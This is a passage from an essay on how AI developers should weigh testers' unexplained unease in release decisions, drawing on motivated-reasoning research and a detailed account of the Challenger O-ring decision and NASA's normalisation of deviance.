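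Averaging separate ratings reduces the random part of the disagreement. When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' judgements of each patient, accuracy rose from 0.28 for the typical clinician to 0.35, a bigger gain than the formulas had produced. Fitting a formula to the averaged judgements did not improve accuracy further, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise and kept some of the insight. A company could therefore ask each tester to rate their unease from 0 to 10 before any discussion, then use both the average and the individual scores, because an average of 1 could mean that everyone is slightly doubtful or that two testers out of 20 are certain something is wrong.

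Time limits on objections prevent false alarms from paralyzing a company. In the example with 20 testers, someone would object to two of the six sound releases each year. If each objection could delay a release for at most a week without new evidence, the company would lose about two weeks a year to false alarms.

The limit has a drawback, since some correct warnings take longer than a week to explain. For a hosted chatbot that the company can roll back, it seems reasonable to let the release go ahead when the week ends. For open weights, a named person should instead decide at that point whether to release the model, and sign the reasons for the decision.

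## Motivated reasoning with hunches and with numbers

A release officer who signs the reasons for a decision is answerable for them only if other people can check them, and nobody can check "it felt wrong". A tester might say it out of concern about the model, or because a rival team built it, because a delay would bring publicity, or because they never liked the project. A manager who wants to launch can just as easily report a good feeling. Neither need be lying, because in motivated reasoning people's wishes influence their beliefs, and the resulting beliefs feel like any others.

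### Room for a convenient answer

In *Elastic Justification*, Hsee (1996) distinguishes factors that people think should affect a judgement from factors that they want to consider but know they should not. The second kind has the most influence when the first kind is elastic, meaning vague enough to support several answers. Suppose a manager wants to release a model before a competitor does, and the company's limit for a certain failure is 2% of conversations. The manager can't justify a release if tests put the rate at exactly 3%, but if they show only that it is between 1% and 5%, the manager can settle on 1.5% and sincerely believe it. A hunch is even more elastic, because no range limits what the manager can conclude from it.

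People also avoid information that would make a convenient choice harder to defend. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang let people choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the chooser still got $6 or $5, but did not know which option was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% did not. When the $6 option did leave the stranger with $1, only 38% of choosers picked the equal split. The groups were small, but Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations.

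Sharing responsibility had a similar effect. The economics blog post *Moral Wiggle Room* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) describes a version in which a third person lost out only if two choosers both took the $6. Each chooser was then much more likely to take it.

These experiments involved a few dollars and no safety decisions, so they can't show how often professionals behave like this. But they suggest looking for launch teams that leave out a test whose result might be awkward, and for people approving a release who each assume that someone else would have objected. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it, as members of a launch team may well do.

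### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch the previous evening. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes long extracts from testimony by the engineers and their managers.

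The forecast for the morning was below freezing. On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past the main O-ring in two joints. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the used boosters, had found blackened grease between the seals. He argued that cold rubber hardens and takes longer to close a gap. If the main O-ring moved too slowly, the backup might not seal either.

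Boisjoly's concern was more than unarticulated unease because he could name the cause, but he could not say how likely the seals were to fail. When NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F (24°C) had also leaked soot. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more, but he had no further evidence. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get better measurements of how quickly the O-rings spring back.

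Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. The shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules, and he thought the new one might keep it on the ground until April.

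Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they needed a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Thiokol came back on the line, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The senior officials in charge of the launch never learned that Thiokol had objected.

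Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not prove it. The data were inconclusive, which would normally have stopped the launch, but with the burden of proof reversed, the launch could go ahead.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Lund and Mason remembered an unemotional discussion of the engineering facts. Both accounts can be true, because managers whose company depends on a customer may find that customer's arguments more convincing without noticing why.

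### Evidence in the flight records

NASA and Thiokol looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage that night, but they compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Temperatures for those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. They left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about temperature, according to an explanation reprinted in Cherry's teaching handout *Challenger*.

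With every flight included, the pattern is easy to see. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, and on three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the Commission chose the cutoff between warm and cold after seeing the data. But an engineer with the full list could have done the calculation that evening.

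In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis. They argued that proof the launch was unsafe had to be a probability, since O-ring damage is partly a matter of chance. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of damage changes with temperature, to 23 earlier launches. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), the launch temperature. Waiting until it was 60°F (16°C) would have cut this to about 2%. With the illustrative costs used earlier, delay is worthwhile above 4.8%, so the estimate for 31°F would justify a delay and the estimate for 60°F would not.

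The 13% estimate is uncertain because the statisticians had to extrapolate to 22°F below the coldest previous flight. They also knew by then to examine temperature. Even so, the existing data supported a much higher risk in the cold, so someone could have turned Boisjoly's concern into an explicit estimate before the launch.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) defend the engineers against Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data who had criticised their charts. They point out that the engineers had asked for the data needed to explain the January 1985 leak but had not received it. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his side has a good case. The launch temperature was far outside the engineers' experience, which was a reason to wait even without a regression.

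### How damage became normal

NASA's managers did have explicit numerical limits for O-ring erosion, but the limits kept changing. At first nobody expected any erosion. After it appeared, engineers calculated that erosion could remove at most 0.090 inches from a seal, and relied on a test in which a seal had held with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. In April 1985 an O-ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches, although the latest prediction had been a maximum of 0.070.

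Mulloy responded with a formal launch constraint, which required managers to address the problem before each flight, and then waived it six times in a row. In December a Thiokol engineer wrote asking NASA to close its file on the erosion, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because she expected to find misconduct. After years of studying NASA's records, she describes it in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) as "mistake, not misconduct". She found that managers had followed NASA's rules in several decisions that the Commission had treated as violations. She uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people gradually come to accept departures from what they had originally expected. Damage on one flight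 might be followed by several flights without any, which made the problem seem under control, and when damage became frequent, it seemed routine.

Vaughan also thinks that the Commission oversimplified the story. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the Commission called the seven who opposed the launch but none who favoured it. Boisjoly had testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol made a single statement in favour of launching. He and Vaughan could both be right, because some of the engineers may have supported the launch silently or spoken from another site.

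Money still affected what people paid attention to. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints, because NASA lost expensive boosters at sea when the parachutes failed. On the joints, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings."

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette because NASA treated each safe return as a sign that the next flight was less risky. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry after insulating foam damaged its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found the same pattern of growing tolerance and compared NASA's record of acceptable damage to an "elastic waistband". But the Board rejected Feynman's comparison, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's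 staff thought each flight was safe.

If the Board is right, people needed to understand better how little a run of successes proves, and telling them not to take reckless risks would not have helped. Even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 38% (0.96²⁴). A company that has released several models without visible harm is in a similar position, with far fewer cases to go on.

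### Four ways to bend an estimate

AI developers make the same kinds of choices when they prepare a risk estimate.

| Choice | NASA and Thiokol | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Which dangers to assess** | The launch rules set no limit for joint temperature | Anthropic's February 2026 threat models left out cyberattacks by users |
| **Where to put the cut-off** | Tolerable erosion rose from 0.095 to 0.125 inches | Anthropic changed its cut-off in the virus trial from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 |
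| **What to ask or count** | They compared only the damaged flights | The lowest answer in the Opus 4.6 survey covered everything below 50% |
| **Who has to prove the case** | Engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe | OpenAI's testers had only their impressions to set against HH's good metrics |

There is no public evidence that Anthropic made any of these choices to get a convenient answer, and its decision to give Opus 4 stronger safeguards was the less convenient option. But an outsider who sees only the final grade cannot tell whether motivated reasoning influenced the choices behind it.

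The advantage of written estimates is that people can find the bias in them. METR found the problem with the survey by reading the question, and the Commission found the missing flights by asking for the full record. Nobody can check a manager's good feeling this way. But a written estimate is better only if, before the launch, someone outside the launch team sees how it was made.

### Money on both sides

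An AI company earns money from releases, and employees who own shares benefit from whatever investors reward. An employee with $2 million in shares gains or loses $140,000 when the price moves 7%. The usual worry is that this makes staff too willing to release a model, particularly if a competitor is about to launch.

Investors can reward a delay too. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November 2026, after the company announced that it had postponed training its next model. It is hard to know how much of the rise the delay caused. The shares had begun trading only that month, and the announcement also covered tighter security and proposals for new laws. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, so investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the company had something very powerful.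 Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Anthropic also had its reputation to consider. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

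Outsiders therefore can't treat a delay as a pure sacrifice or as proof that a company's stated fears are real. None of this shows that the delay was insincere, and the company did lose time in a close race. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. A company can't answer that suspicion with a vague reason, but if it names a specific fault, outsiders can look for it.

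Staff can also have private reasons to want a delay. Teams inside a company compete for computing power and launch dates, so a team working on a different model may benefit from doubts about this one.

### An asymmetric rule

One remedy is to let developers pause because of unease they can't explain, but never let them accept a good feeling in place of evidence that a model is safe.

The strongest argument for this rule is about incentives. If most people at a company gain from a release, a colleague who objects is usually speaking against their own interest, which makes the objection more believable. A manager who feels fine about the launch would probably have felt fine about many harmful models too. Suppose the manager feels fine about 95% of harmless models and 80% of harmful ones. If 5% of models are harmful, the manager's feeling fine about one lowers the probability that it is harmful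 only to about 4.2%. The rule also suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing open weights.

The argument is weaker if it rests on accuracy alone. In the second Riga study, doctors' feeling that an illness was mild had a larger effect on the risk score than their feeling that something was wrong. Reassurance from a skilled person can therefore be good evidence, and a strict rule would discard it. Such a rule would also have ruled out Anthropic's reliance on an officer's impression of Mythos Preview. A more workable version would let people use their reassurance to design a trial, but not to skip one. An officer who thinks a model cannot replace a researcher could name ten tasks they expect it to fail and have someone else run them.

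The rule would also prevent staff from using unexplained unease about a delay to argue for a release. That is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot but harder to defend when waiting could be disastrous, as in the earlier example of a model that finds security flaws.

Hardy in effect applied half of this rule in 1986, when he said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Because Thiokol's objection could stop the launch, anyone who wanted to fly had a reason to get Thiokol to withdraw it, and within about an hour Thiokol did. Hardy did not apply the other half, which would have required new evidence for the withdrawal. Even that might not have been enough, because Mason testified that the managers had discussed tests in which badly damaged O-rings still sealed. Most of the sealing tests were done at ordinary temperatures, and NASA's two tests at 30°F did not use a real joint. A company therefore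 has to insist on evidence about the particular concern, and let the person who raised it judge whether the evidence addresses it.

If unexplained objections carry weight, people have a reason to make them strategically. Suppose an honest tester feels uneasy about 60% of harmful models and 10% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. With a base rate of 1%, an objection raises the probability of harm to 5.7%, which is above the earlier 4.8% threshold for a delay. Now suppose the tester also objects to one release in five for private reasons, regardless of the model. The tester then objects to 68% of harmful models and 28% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio falls to 2.4 and the probability of harm after an objection falls to 2.4%. That no longer justifies a delay, but it is still above the threshold of about 1.2% for the quick check described earlier. The rule is therefore safest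 when an unexplained objection leads only to a short look at the model, and a longer pause requires something more.

Recording concerns early makes it harder to raise objections for strategic reasons. Testers could write down their impressions before they know which team built a candidate model or when it will launch, and declare any shares they hold or competing projects they work on. Boisjoly wrote to Lund on 31 July 1985 that "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight", so nobody could plausibly say that he invented his concern the night before the Challenger launch.

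Outside reviewers can help if they are independent and regularly present. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that NASA's internal safety staff got its money and authority from the organisation it was checking, while an outside panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. After Challenger, NASA set up a new headquarters safety office, but the safety offices at its centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic avoids part of this problem.

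A company can also track how often past warnings and reassurances proved right, provided that it counts problems that fell short of disaster. Every shuttle flight before January 1986 had returned safely, so if only disasters counted, Boisjoly's memo would have been recorded as a false alarm and the managers' confidence as correct every time. Counting damaged seals would have shown trouble on seven of the 24 flights. An AI company could likewise count the serious faults it finds in its models, whether or not they harmed any user.
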